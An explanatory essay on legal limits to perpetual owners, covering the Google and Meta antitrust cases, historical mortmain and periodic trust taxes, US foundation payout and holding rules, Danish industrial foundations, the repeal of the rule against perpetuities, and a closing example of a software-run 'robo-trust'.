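Vaheesan (2026), a critic of Google, accepts in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the company first won its users with a better search engine. The search case was about how Google kept those users. According to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), Google paid tens of billions of dollars a year to be the exclusive default search engine on other companies' products, which deprived rivals of the means to compete.

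Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals and ordered it to share some search data and supply search results to competitors. These remedies last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that Google can still pay Apple to offer its search engine on iPhones. The order took effect on 3 February 2026, but in May Google still did not have to hand over any data, because a technical committee had not yet set the licence terms or privacy safeguards.

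Google argues on appeal that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law. The government wants Google's payments for default status banned as well. The states that joined the suit warn that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Both sides asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the case began.

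The advertising case concerns the software that sells space on websites. A publisher's ad server manages the space, and an ad exchange runs an auction for it. Google owns leading products of both kinds. The court found that Google had unlawfully tied them together and manipulated auctions in its own favour (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). The government asked Judge Leonie Brinkema to make Google sell both products, but she refused.

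She did order Google to connect its products to rival systems, share data and stop favouring itself in bidding. The Department of Justice (2026) calls this "substantial relief" and points out that Google offered further concessions during and after the remedies trial. Montoya thinks the rulings change very little. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission had concluded that only selling part of Google's services would fix the same conduct.

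The government's strongest argument for making Google sell its ad exchange was that conduct rules are hard to police. It warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Google estimated that the exchange handles 55 million requests a second, and argued that splitting it off would endanger a service that publishers depend on. The court's remedy includes an antitrust monitor, but the monitor has to keep checking the auctions for as long as the order lasts. A new owner of the exchange would have had much less reason to favour Google's other products.

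The Meta case failed at an earlier stage. The FTC challenged the company's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, neither of which it had blocked at the time. It defined the market as "personal social networking services", which centre on friends and family, and left out the video services TikTok and YouTube. Judge James Boasberg included them and found that Meta did not currently have a monopoly. Meta says in its appeal papers, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's. In October 2026 the FTC was still asking the appeals court to revive the case. Delay helped Meta because the FTC had to prove a present monopoly in a market that kept changing during the case.

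The federal agencies have failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, and Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* notes that trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. The market value of Alphabet, Google's parent, rose from roughly $1.1 trillion in October 2020 to $4.11 trillion in September 2026, which shows how much an owner can grow between a lawsuit and a final judgment. ABC News reports that its shares rose 45% in the year after the search remedy. Enthusiasm for its AI products explains much of that rise, so it does not measure the profits of monopoly.

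### What antitrust cannot reach

Antitrust cases concern particular markets, so the law does little to limit an owner with a modest share of many markets. Suppose an owner has a firm with 5% of each market in a country, then buys a second firm of the same size in each. The owner now has a tenth of the country's business, but each purchase has raised the concentration index by only 50 points, half the increase at which the agencies begin to presume harm. The 2023 guidelines let the agencies consider a series of acquisitions together, but they would still have to show that the acquisitions had harmed competition in some market, or probably would.

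Around 1970, the Justice Department tried to extend section 7 of the Clayton Act to conglomerates that were buying companies in unrelated industries. It sued ITT, which had begun in telephones and was buying businesses in fields such as insurance, vending and fire sprinklers. The department lost two cases in the trial courts and settled in 1971, before the Supreme Court could rule on its theory.

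Small stakes spread across competing firms might also weaken competition. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that American air fares were 3% to 7% higher because the same investment funds owned shares in rival airlines. Other economists dispute their method. The exemption for passive investment also makes such holdings hard to challenge.

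Antitrust law deliberately allows companies to grow without limit through lawful success. A company that expands by making better products and reinvesting its profits makes no acquisition that section 7 would cover and commits no exclusionary act under section 2. In 2004 the Supreme Court went further and described the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, as part of what attracts investment and innovation. Customers often gain from this rule, since a firm that feared prosecution for succeeding might compete less hard. But the rule leaves the retained return r in the accumulation formula without any legal limit, however large the owner becomes.

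Antitrust law also largely exempts political influence. In the 1950s a group of railways ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, partly through organisations that appeared independent. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act did not apply to a genuine attempt to influence legislation, even if the purpose was to destroy a competitor. The exemption protects the right to petition the government and applies to companies of any size.

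Influence can also affect enforcement. In April 1971 President Richard Nixon ordered the Justice Department to drop an appeal in one of the ITT cases, though he soon backed down. An ITT subsidiary later pledged money towards the Republican convention, but investigators never proved that the pledge had bought ITT's settlement. The FTC was once more independent of the White House than the Justice Department was, but a recent Supreme Court decision has left it just as dependent, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

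## Taxes and payout rules for owners that never die, 1849 to 2026

Antitrust law lets a company reinvest whatever it earns lawfully, but tax law can reduce what an owner keeps. An owner that never dies escapes inheritance tax, so legislators have used two substitutes. One is a tax charged at regular intervals, and the other is a rule that the owner must spend part of its money each year.

### Taxes in place of death duties

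In medieval England, an abbey paid for its licence once, when it acquired the land. An edict of 1749 similarly charged a fifth or a sixth of the value of property when it passed into mortmain, according to Garroy and Gérard (2024) in *La taxe annuelle compensatoire des droits de succession anno 2024*. In February 1849 France introduced an annual tax instead. Bougault (1926), in *La Taxe de mainmorte et les Entreprises concédées*, explains that the tax replaced the transfer duties the state would often have collected if individuals had owned the same land and buildings. He thought the motive was revenge on owners that seldom sold and never died.

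The tax applied to local governments, public institutions and joint-stock companies. France's highest administrative court refused to extend it to bodies that the law did not name, so some companies escaped because their legal form was slightly different. A 1903 law closed this gap by extending the tax to every body, except ordinary partnerships, that had an existence of its own and continued when its members changed. Railway companies still paid no tax on their stations or the station restaurants, because that property belonged to the public domain.

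From 1920 companies paid 1.30 francs for every franc of basic land tax. The land tax was 10% of a property's net income, so the charge came to 13% of that income. When the land tax rose to 18% in 1927, the legislature cut the multiplier to 0.72, which kept the charge at almost exactly 13%. On property yielding 5% a year, this cost the owner 0.65% of the property's value each year. The tax did not cover shares and bonds, so a company could pay less by owning less land.

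Britain took longer to act. A plan of 1853 for an annual tax of sixpence in the pound (2.5%) on corporate property met fierce opposition in Parliament, according to Dickens Journals Online. A change of government ended another attempt in 1859. A parliamentary return of 1882 counted nearly 2 million acres on which no succession duty, the tax on inherited land, was paid. *Lands and Property in Mortmain*, in the Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout, reprints the figures, which exclude trading companies and put the property's annual value at about £10.4 million.

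In 1885 Parliament imposed a duty of 5% a year on the net income from property held by corporate bodies and by trustees of permanent trusts that escaped death duties (*Customs and Inland Revenue Act, 1885*, Irish Statute Book). In the debate, reported in Hansard, the MP J. G. Hubbard argued that the state was in effect "joint heir" to every subject who died, and that corporations escaped its claim because they never died. He thought 5% of income was equivalent to a succession duty of about 9% on capital.

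The exemptions left most of the property untaxed. The Irish Statute Book's *Duties on Property of Bodies Corporate and Unincorporate* lists as exempt property used for religion, charity, education, science or the arts, the property of businesses, and anything acquired with voluntary gifts in the previous 30 years. Arthur Arnold, another MP, objected that exempting charities' land encouraged the kind of ownership that the mortmain laws had tried to prevent. Hubbard replied that charities were only trustees and did not enjoy the income. He wanted to tax bodies that did, such as those in the City of London.

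At 5%, the property in the 1882 return would have produced about £500,000 a year before costs. By 1959, after decades of inflation, the duty raised only about £150,000. The Chancellor abolished it because many of the payments were not worth the trouble of collecting, according to Hansard (1959).

Belgium still has its version of the tax. Most Belgian associations could not own property in their own names until 1921, when parliament let non-profit associations become legal persons. Legislators feared a return of mortmain, since a non-profit has no shares for anyone to inherit. The tax authorities wanted an annual tax of 0.50% on all of a non-profit's assets but settled for 0.10%, because the higher rate would have made the new legal form unaffordable. The rate reached 0.17% in 1961 and stayed there until 2024. Garroy and Gérard report that in 2003 the country's Court of Audit questioned whether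 such a small yield justified the cost of the tax.

Since 2024 a non-profit has paid nothing on its first €50,000 of assets and rising rates above that, up to 0.45% on anything over €500,000. One with €1 million pays €3,300 instead of €1,700, while one with less than €346,000 pays no more than before. The government expected to gain €82 million, but legislators then widened the exceptions, in some cases at the last minute. Organisations in health care, sport, education, culture and a few other fields could exclude 62.3% of their assets from the tax, which brought their top rate back to 0.17%.

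Two abbeys, the charity Caritas and several other bodies challenged the law. In December 2025 Belgium's constitutional court annulled the reduction because the reasons for favouring those fields applied equally to other fields (Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt 159/2025* (2025)). It let the reduction continue until the end of 2026 at the latest, to give parliament time to replace it.

The Belgian tax also does not cover some forms of control. A foundation can control a company by holding and voting its shares while passing the dividends to certificate holders. The foundation owes no tax on those shares because the certificate holders enjoy their economic value.

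### Charging trusts every ten or thirty years

A British trust can keep property out of its beneficiaries' estates for generations, so Parliament has taxed some trusts periodically since the 1970s. In 2006 it extended the tax to most new trusts that people create during their lifetimes. Every ten years the trustees pay up to 6% of the trust's value above a threshold, currently £325,000. In a simple case, a trust with £5 million pays 6% of £4,675,000, or £280,500. If property leaves the trust between these ten-year charges, the trustees pay a proportionate amount. Charities are exempt.

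The 6% maximum is 30% of the 20% rate on lifetime gifts into such trusts. Ignoring the threshold and any growth, ten charges of 6% would take about 46% of a fund over a century, while a 40% inheritance tax every 33 years would take about 78%. Until April 2026 a trust could often avoid the charge altogether by holding a family business or a farm. Full relief now covers only the first £2.5 million of such property, and trustees pay up to 3% on the rest.

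Every 30 years, Germany taxes a family foundation as if its property were passing to two children, at rates of up to 30%. The United States has no comparable periodic tax on private trusts and instead taxes transfers that skip a generation.

### Taxing retained profits

The United States taxes some companies for retaining too much profit, but the aim is to protect the income tax. Shareholders owe income tax on dividends, so they can postpone it if their company keeps its profits. Under the accumulated earnings tax, a company that retains profits to help its shareholders avoid tax owes an additional 20% on the profits its business does not reasonably need to keep. Congress first imposed a tax of this kind on companies themselves in 1921.

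Suppose a company has $10 million left after ordinary tax and needs $6 million for a new factory and working capital. If it pays no dividend, it may owe a 20% tax on the other $4 million, or $800,000. Most companies can accumulate $250,000 without justifying it.

The tax does little to limit a company's size, since a credible plan to expand is a good reason for the company to keep its money. It would also be hard to apply to a company whose only shareholder is a tax-exempt charity, because there would be no shareholder tax to avoid.

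In 1936 Congress imposed a harsher tax, of 7% to 27% on undistributed profits, which applied even if a company had a good reason for keeping them. *Free Cash Flow, Shareholder Value, and the Undistributed Profits Tax of 1936 and 1937* (Christie and Nanda, 1994) found that companies raised their dividends in response. Business leaders hated the tax, and Congress cut it sharply in 1938 and soon let it expire.

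The table compares these charges for an owner whose property earns 5% a year. The last column shows roughly how much each reduces the annual return.

| Charge | What it takes | Cost as a share of capital each year |
|---|---|---|
| France, companies' land and buildings, 1920s | 13% of net income | 0.65% |
| Britain, corporate bodies, 1885 to 1959 | 5% of net income | 0.25% |
| Belgium, non-profits, since 2024 | Up to 0.45% of assets | Up to 0.45% |
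| Britain, many trusts | Up to 6% of value every ten years | Up to 0.6% |
| Germany, family foundations | Up to 30% of value every 30 years | Up to 1.2% |
| United States, accumulated earnings tax | 20% of unjustified retained profits | Up to 1% |

If an owner earned 5% a year after inflation and spent nothing, its wealth would still grow by at least 3.8% a year under any one of these taxes. If total wealth grew by 3% a year, the owner's share would keep rising. The taxes recover some of the revenue that governments lose when property never passes to an heir, but they are too low to stop a thrifty owner's wealth from growing faster than everyone else's.

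### Patman and the Tax Reform Act of 1969

American legislators went further with foundations because some foundations controlled large businesses. After Edsel Ford died in 1943 and his father Henry in 1947, the Ford Foundation held about 90% of the Ford Motor Company's shares. The family kept all the voting shares. Because gifts to charity were exempt from estate tax, the family did not have to sell control of the company to pay the tax.

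Wright Patman, a Democratic congressman from Texas, began investigating foundations in 1961. His staff examined 534 of them, and he wrote in his first report, in 1962, that more than 100 owned at least 10% of at least one class of a company's shares. He complained that businesses with tax-exempt owners competed unfairly with others, that donors borrowed from their own foundations, and that too little money reached charity. The Treasury was less hostile. In a 1965 report, it judged that most foundations behaved well but confirmed that these abuses occurred.

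The Tax Reform Act of 1969 imposed special rules on private foundations, which are charities usually funded by one person, family or company. The rules generally do not cover churches, universities and hospitals.

The Act required each foundation to distribute all its income or a set percentage of its investment assets, whichever was larger. Congress fixed the percentage at 5% in 1976. During the inflation of the 1970s, the income requirement forced foundations to pay out interest that only offset rising prices, so Congress dropped it in 1981. A foundation whose investments averaged $100 million over a year now has until the end of the next year to distribute about $5 million. Grants and reasonable administrative costs count towards this. A foundation that falls short owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and a further 100% if it still does not distribute the money.

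Another rule limits foundations' control of companies. A foundation and its insiders (its main donors, their families and its managers) may together own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. A family that owns 20% of a company therefore cannot have its foundation buy another 20%. A foundation that receives too many shares as a gift generally has five years to dispose of the excess. The tax for breaking the rule starts at 10% of the excess and can reach 200%, which is high enough to work as a ban.

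The self-dealing rules bar most sales, loans and leases between a foundation and its insiders, even when the terms favour the foundation. Before 1969 such deals were often lawful if the price was fair, but tax officials found fairness hard to check. A foundation may still pay an insider a reasonable salary.

Congress also considered limiting foundations' lifespans. Senator Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee persuaded the Senate Finance Committee to approve a clause ending a foundation's tax exemption after 40 years, but the full Senate removed it by a wide margin. Supporters thought that a donor who had received a tax deduction should not direct public benefits for ever. Opponents replied that age did not make a foundation less useful and that some research took decades. In 1965 the Treasury had suggested a milder rule, which Congress did not adopt either, that would have limited donors and their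 associates to a quarter of a foundation's board seats after 25 years.

### Exceptions and changes since 1969

Some owners fall outside the limit on business holdings. A trust for a school in Hershey, Pennsylvania, controls about four-fifths of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company, which is allowed because the law treats the trust as part of a school. In 2022 the founder of the clothing company Patagonia and his family gave all the company's nonvoting shares, 98% of its stock, to an organisation that is not a private foundation and can campaign politically. They put the voting shares in a separate trust.

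In 2018 Congress added an exception for foundations that own an entire business, largely because of the food company Newman's Own. The actor Paul Newman had left the company to his foundation, which otherwise faced a deadline to sell most of it. To qualify, a foundation must own all the voting shares and cannot have bought any of them. The company must pay all its net operating income, except for a reasonable reserve, to the foundation within 120 days of the end of each tax year. Donors and their relatives cannot be directors or employees of the company, and most of the foundation's board must be independent of both the company and the donor's family.

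This exception removes the limit on control but sets stricter limits on retained income and self-dealing. The company cannot build up profits beyond its reserve, but the foundation can invest whatever it does not have to spend. The foundation must still distribute 5% of its investment assets, including the value of the business, each year.

Since 2020, private foundations have also paid a flat 1.39% tax on their investment income. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to raise the rate to as much as 10% for foundations with at least $5 billion in assets. The Senate dropped that increase from the bill, but the final law, enacted in July, raised a similar tax on the richest private universities from 1.4% to as much as 8%, starting in 2026.

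### Whether 5% became a ceiling

Akash Deep and Peter Frumkin, in *The Foundation Payout Puzzle* (2001), studied nearly 300 foundations over about 25 years and found that they paid out just under 5% a year on average. They thought many boards had come to treat the legal minimum as the normal amount. A board that wants its foundation to last for ever has an obvious reason to do this.

Other evidence suggests that some foundations pay out more than 5%. Loren Renz's *Understanding and Benchmarking Foundation Payout* (2012), which covered more than 1,000 large endowed foundations from 2007 to 2009, found that most distributed more than the minimum. But the financial crash in the middle of that period shrank foundations' assets, so grants that boards had already promised became a larger share of those assets. Small foundations that receive new gifts every year often spend well over 5%, since they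 don't depend on an endowment.

Foundations' total assets have grown anyway, from about $30 billion in 1975 to $865 billion in 2014, according to the Foundation Center, a research organisation. That is about a 29-fold increase, while American household wealth grew roughly 15-fold. But the number of foundations quadrupled and new donors supplied much of the money, so the increase does not show that existing foundations outgrew the economy.

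The history of the Carnegie Corporation of New York is a better test of the payout rule. Andrew Carnegie gave it $135 million, most of it in 1911, and its endowment is now a little over $4 billion. After inflation, that is close to the original sum, even though the corporation has given money away for over a century. The American economy has grown more than twentyfold in that time, so the corporation's share of the country's wealth has fallen sharply. The payout rule has applied for only about half of that period, so it cannot be the only cause of the decline.

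The arithmetic supports the same conclusion, since a foundation that earns 5% after inflation and spends 5% has a retained return r of about zero. It grows faster than the rest of the economy only if it earns several percentage points more than it pays out. For example, the Lilly Endowment, which holds roughly a tenth of the drug company Eli Lilly, grew from about $21 billion at the end of 2020 to about $80 billion at the end of 2024 as the company's share price rose sharply. A fixed payout percentage cannot prevent gains like these. Foundations also have until the following year to pay, so a fast-growing one distributes less than 5% of its current wealth.

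The payout rule is therefore a much stronger limit than any of the taxes in the table. It is also more predictable than the reasonableness test in the Holdeen case. Its main weakness is that it applies only to private foundations, so a company that keeps its profits or a university with a large endowment does not have to make these payouts.

### Denmark's industrial foundations

Denmark allows an industrial foundation to control a large company indefinitely, which the 1969 Act generally prohibits. Danish law also sets no fixed percentage that the foundation must pay out. The founder gives up the shares for good, and nobody owns the foundation. Its board must follow the charter, and a public authority supervises the foundation. Foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk.

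Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did at least as well as other listed companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and three colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, changed their managers less often and survived longer. These findings do not support the prediction of critics, who expect such companies to perform badly because no shareholder can profit by taking them over and replacing poor managers.

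These studies cannot show that foundation ownership causes good performance. Founders are more likely to endow a foundation with a successful company than with a failing one, and a few very successful firms can dominate the results in a small country. Governance also seems to matter. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that companies did better when the foundation's board kept some distance from the company's management.

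A foundation's charter can also restrict the company it owns. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own at least 51% of the brewer's capital, which limited how many new shares the company could sell. In 2007 the foundation changed the charter to let it own as little as 25% of the capital, as long as it kept 51% of the votes. Carlsberg could then raise money to help buy a large British brewer without the foundation losing control.

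The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk but only about 28% of the shares. In October 2025, after a dispute over how quickly to renew the company's board, the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's chair took over the following month. American law would have forced the foundation to give up most of its votes long before then. It would also have required much larger grants than the foundation awarded in 2024, which came to about 10 billion kroner, roughly 1% of its assets.

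## The repeal of limits on perpetual trusts, 1983 to 2026

An American private foundation must pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, but a family trust need not. The main limit on family trusts was the rule against perpetuities, which in practice let a donor tie up property for about a century. Since the 1980s many states have abolished that rule for trusts or extended its period to several hundred years. Lawyers call a trust that uses these laws a perpetual trust or dynasty trust.

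### Why a tax made long trusts attractive

American estate tax falls on property that people can pass on when they die. Suppose a woman leaves a fund in a trust that pays income to her daughter for life, then to her granddaughter for life, and then passes to her great-grandchildren. The daughter's right to income ends when she dies, so she has no share of the fund to pass on and her estate owes no tax on it. The same is true of the granddaughter. Before 1986, a family could therefore pay the tax once, at the woman's death, and avoid it for the next two generations.

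Congress closed this gap in 1986 with the generation-skipping transfer tax, which applies when property passes to someone two or more generations below the donor. Its rate is the top estate tax rate, now 40%, according to ThinkAdvisor (2022). But Congress let each donor exempt a fixed sum, at first $1 million, and the exemption had no time limit. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach explain in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005) that Congress relied on state perpetuities law to end exempt trusts. If a state abolished its rule against perpetuities, the exemption could last for ever.

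The exemption has since grown. According to the IRS, the American tax agency, the estate tax exemption was $5.49 million for 2017 and $11.18 million for 2018, and is $15 million for 2026. The generation-skipping exemption is also $15 million, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), so a married couple can shelter $30 million. The current law has no expiry date.

The exemption covers the original sum and any growth in its value, so advisers suggest funding the trust with assets that are likely to appreciate. Cronan notes that a couple can also have the trust buy insurance on their lives, and the insurer's payment then goes into the exempt fund.

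A trust that starts with $15 million, earns 5% a year after income tax and pays nothing out will hold about $2 billion after a century. If a 40% tax fell on the whole fund every 25 years, it would hold about $256 million. The tax would cut the retained return r from 5% to about 2.9% a year. If total wealth grew by 3% a year, the exempt trust's share of it would rise and the taxed trust's share would slowly fall. This comparison exaggerates the tax saving for an ordinary family, because heirs who inherit outright have their own exemptions and most families spend some of the income.

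Descendants can have a good deal of control over the fund without owning it. A typical trust gives each generation a "special power of appointment", the right to choose which descendants receive the property next, either outright or in a further trust. Holders cannot use this power to give the property to themselves or their creditors, so tax law does not treat them as owners.

### The states repeal the rule

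Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had dropped the rule before the 1986 tax, South Dakota in 1983, and gained little from it. In 1985 the average trust account was worth $228,000 in South Dakota and $393,000 nationally. *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2006) found that abolishing the rule brought a state no extra trust business until the tax existed. This suggests that few donors wanted to control their property forever. The first people to benefit from abolishing the rule are often the donor's great-great-grandchildren, whom the donor will probably never meet.

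The tax gave donors a reason to look for a state with no time limit on trusts. In 1995 Delaware abolished the rule for personal property held in trust, which includes shares, bonds and cash. The bill's official summary said that other states had gained a competitive advantage, and referred to Delaware's "continued vigilance in maintaining its role as a leading jurisdiction". A Delaware trust can still hold land directly for only 110 years, but a donor can put the land in a company and give the trust the company's shares.

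Other states soon followed, often at the request of their banks. The New Jersey Bankers Association sponsored the state's repeal so that its members would not lose customers to Delaware, South Dakota and Alaska. Arizona's legislative staff described the state's bill as an effort to keep local donors from setting up their trusts elsewhere.

The table gives some of the periods now available for new trusts.

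| Place | Longest period | Since |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | No limit | 1983 |
| Delaware | No limit, except for land held directly | 1995 |
| Illinois | No limit | 1998 |
| Nevada | 365 years | 2005 |
| England and Wales | 125 years | 2010 |
| Texas | 300 years | 2021 |
| Florida | 1,000 years | 2022 |
| Minnesota | 500 years | 2025 |

Counts of the states that allow perpetual trusts vary because some states still limit how long a trust can last but set the limit very high. About half of states now allow perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts, according to *Dynasty trust*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*, by the law firm Gislason & Hunter, counts more than 30 other states that allow trusts to last longer than 90 years. It presents Minnesota's change to a 500-year limit as a way to compete with those states for business.

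Some of these laws may conflict with state constitutions. Horowitz and Sitkoff (2014), in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, found that nine state constitutions prohibit "perpetuities", and that five of those states nevertheless allow perpetual trusts by statute. They argue that the bans were aimed at entails, which a perpetual trust closely resembles. But in 2010 a North Carolina appeals court upheld that state's law allowing perpetual trusts, although the state constitution calls perpetuities and monopolies "contrary to the genius of a free state". The court read the constitution as prohibiting only limits on the sale of property, and trustees can usually sell the property they hold.

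### England's fixed period

Parliament kept a deadline for England and Wales but simplified it. Under the 2009 Act, which took effect in April 2010, nearly all new trusts have a perpetuity period of 125 years, whatever the trust deed says, so nobody has to identify a life in being or trace a king's descendants. If a gift might vest too late, the court waits to see whether it does.

The Act also ended most limits on accumulation. The trustees of a new private trust may add income to capital for the full 125 years, more than twice as long as Peter Thellusson's fund accumulated. But charities can generally accumulate income for only 21 years or for the donor's lifetime, so that the public benefits from it within a reasonable time. American law instead gives charities more freedom than it gives families.

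The Law Commission, which proposed the reform, considered a study of the economic effects of abolishing England's perpetuities rule but gave up because it could not get enough data. It therefore based the choice of 125 years on a judgement about how long the dead should have control, rather than on evidence about wealth. British donors have less to gain from a very long trust, since many trusts pay a charge of up to 6% every ten years.

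### The movement of trust money

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used the annual reports that banks and trust companies file with four US federal regulators, which list each institution's trust assets and number of accounts. They studied personal trusts from 1985 to 2003, excluding pension funds and commercial trusts. They compared the change in each state's trust assets after repeal with the change over the same years in states that had kept the rule. This method controlled for permanent differences between states and for nationwide changes such as a rise in share prices.

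On average, repeal increased a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion, or 20%, and the average account by about $200,000. The average state had about $19 billion of trust assets in 2003. Seventeen states had repealed the rule by then, so the total effect was roughly $100 billion, or about a tenth of all the trust assets in the reports.

The 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from $11 billion to $200 billion. When the model included a separate long-term trend for each state, the average gain fell to about $4 billion but remained statistically significant. The data cover only institutions that report to federal regulators, so the true movement was probably larger. They also do not show how much of the money was in new trusts and how much had left older trusts in other states.

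The effect of repeal depended heavily on state income tax. States that did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere gained about $14 billion each, or perhaps half that after an adjustment for an odd result in the model. States that taxed this income gained no detectable business. Maryland repealed the rule in 1998 but taxed such trusts, and its average account remained about half the size of Delaware's.

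A state's tax on retained income matters because income kept in a perpetual trust remains exempt from transfer taxes, while money paid to a beneficiary loses that exemption. Federal income tax applies to retained income wherever the trust is, so the donor's choice of state can reduce only the state tax.

New Jersey had earned fees and taxes from the companies it attracted in the earlier race for corporate charters. States charged no fee for creating a private trust, and those that gained the most trust business did not tax the trusts' income. The direct rewards went to local bankers and lawyers. Donors usually name a trustee in the state whose law they want to use, since other states' courts are then more likely to respect their choice. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach estimated that the $100 billion might bring trustees as much as $1 billion a year in fees. So a small, well-organised profession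 was enough to change the law, even if the state's treasury gained little.

Much of the money that moved was probably not exempt from transfer tax. In the two years after Illinois abolished its rule, the average trust account there grew from about $1.4 million to nearly $2.5 million, while the exemption was about $1 million. Families seem to have moved their other trust money along with the exempt part, perhaps because trustees charge lower percentage fees on large accounts.

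More recent figures are much larger but less precise. Cronan cites a total of more than $367 billion in South Dakota trusts at the end of 2020, including trusts that have nothing to do with the exemption. The Pandora Papers, financial records leaked in 2021, showed that some of the state's trust clients were foreign. Galle's estimate of at least $4.5 trillion in permanently exempt trusts covers the whole country. Neither figure shows how much of the money would be in shorter trusts if the states had kept their rules.

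### Why the rule had so few defenders

The rule against perpetuities had survived for three centuries, and most twentieth-century reformers wanted only to correct its absurd results. In *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, Dukeminier and Krier (2003) feared that states were abolishing it "with little if any reflection" on its merits. In *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities, or the RAP Has No Friends*, Dobris (2000) tried to explain why nobody objected to its abolition.

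One of Dobris's reasons is that the public had become used to owners that never die. People accept perpetual companies, charities, university endowments and pension funds, and they often see a large pool of capital as useful. Dobris also thought that Americans resented the rich less than they once had, and that the rule was too technical to hold anyone's attention. A state's voters also have little reason to complain about trusts that mostly belong to people elsewhere. He points out that most Alaskans will never create a perpetual trust, so any harm from Alaska's law falls mainly on other states.

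His essay is based on observation and experience, as he says, so it is not a test of public opinion. But it fits Sitkoff and Schanzenbach's findings, since bankers stood to gain from each repeal and the possible losers were scattered or not yet born.

### Whether trustees' powers make the rule needless

Supporters of repeal argue that modern trust law already deals with the dangers of a trust's old instructions, because trustees can usually sell the property and courts can change harmful terms. In *Which the Deader Hand*, Shepard argues that the rule against perpetuities is too crude and that narrower remedies should address the problems that remain.

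A power of appointment lets each generation decide whether the trust should continue. A donor can also appoint a "trust protector", an outsider with power to change the terms or end the trust. In many states, trustees who have discretion over payments can "decant" the trust by moving its assets into a new one with different terms, usually without going to court.

Courts have also become more willing to intervene, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship. Another Jotwell review describes what the scholars Pennell and Weisbord call the "dead hand paradox", in which donors can now control their property for longer, but the more closely they try to control it, the less likely they are to get what they wanted. For example, a trust might forbid the sale of shares in a company that later fails.

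These powers depend on the trust deed and on the people who hold them. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach accept that a power of appointment in each generation would resolve dead-hand control, and they report that such clauses are standard. But lawyers also told them about donors who leave the clauses out because they want permanent control. Trustees who charge a percentage of the fund lose income if they break it up. The tax exemption also gives families a reason to keep the trust going, because property that leaves it becomes taxable again when its new owner dies.

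The philosopher Lam questions why the state should enforce the wishes of the dead for so long. His examples include an inheritance that depends on grandchildren marrying within a particular faith, and one that requires a widow to smoke five cigarettes a day. Powers to vary a trust can remove conditions like these, but they are not a reason for the state to enforce a dead person's wishes for so long.

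None of this deals with the size of the fund. Trustees who can sell a failing business and buy a better one may make the trust grow faster. Sitkoff points out that perpetual trusts are more likely than ordinary ones to accumulate income. Delaware, Illinois and South Dakota passed laws on accumulation, while in other states the limit on accumulation may have lengthened along with the perpetuities period or may still apply separately. Each descendant receives less as the fund is divided among more of them. If every descendant has two children, the tenth generation will have 1,024 members. But the trustees can still manage the whole fund as a single block, so adding beneficiaries does not divide control.

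### Proposals to restore a limit

Cronan wants to revive two older remedies. A model state law would bring back a form of the early rules against perpetuities, under which courts asked whether a restriction was reasonable. Judges would also create a modern version of the common recovery, the sham lawsuit that let landholders escape an entail. They would do this openly, by interpreting existing laws on changing trusts, decanting and powers of appointment so that living beneficiaries could free the property. Perpetual trusts could continue, but their founders would have less control.

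The judicial half of this plan does not need a legislature to act against its local banks, but someone must bring a case, and beneficiaries who are content with the tax savings have no reason to do so. States that have competed to attract trusts are unlikely to adopt the model law. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach doubted that any interest group would campaign to restore the old rule.

Cronan prefers state law to a federal solution, but Congress has more freedom to act because it created the incentive. It has done something similar before. In 1933 Delaware began to restart the perpetuities period whenever someone exercised a power of appointment, which made an endless chain of trusts possible. Congress made such extensions taxable in trusts created from 1942. The Obama administration proposed ending the generation-skipping exemption after 90 years, but Congress did not adopt the idea. A change like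 this would remove the main reason for creating perpetual trusts without prohibiting them. Evidence from before 1986 suggests that demand would fall, unless donors now value permanence for its own sake.

### Algorithmic dead hands

The case for repeal assumes that human beings will be in charge. *Can Bossy Billionaires Now Boss Forever?* (2012), published by Inequality.org, reports that bankers and lawyers lobbying for perpetual trusts said trustees would soften any restriction that later generations found intolerable.

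The article describes the legal scholar Michael Vincent's reply, a "robo-trust" in which software decides whether to pay a descendant who asks for money. The software assesses the request's sincerity from the descendant's face and words, then checks their income, marriage, religion and past behaviour against the founder's wishes. A human trustee might take pity on the descendant or recognise that the founder's views were out of date, but the software would keep applying those views.

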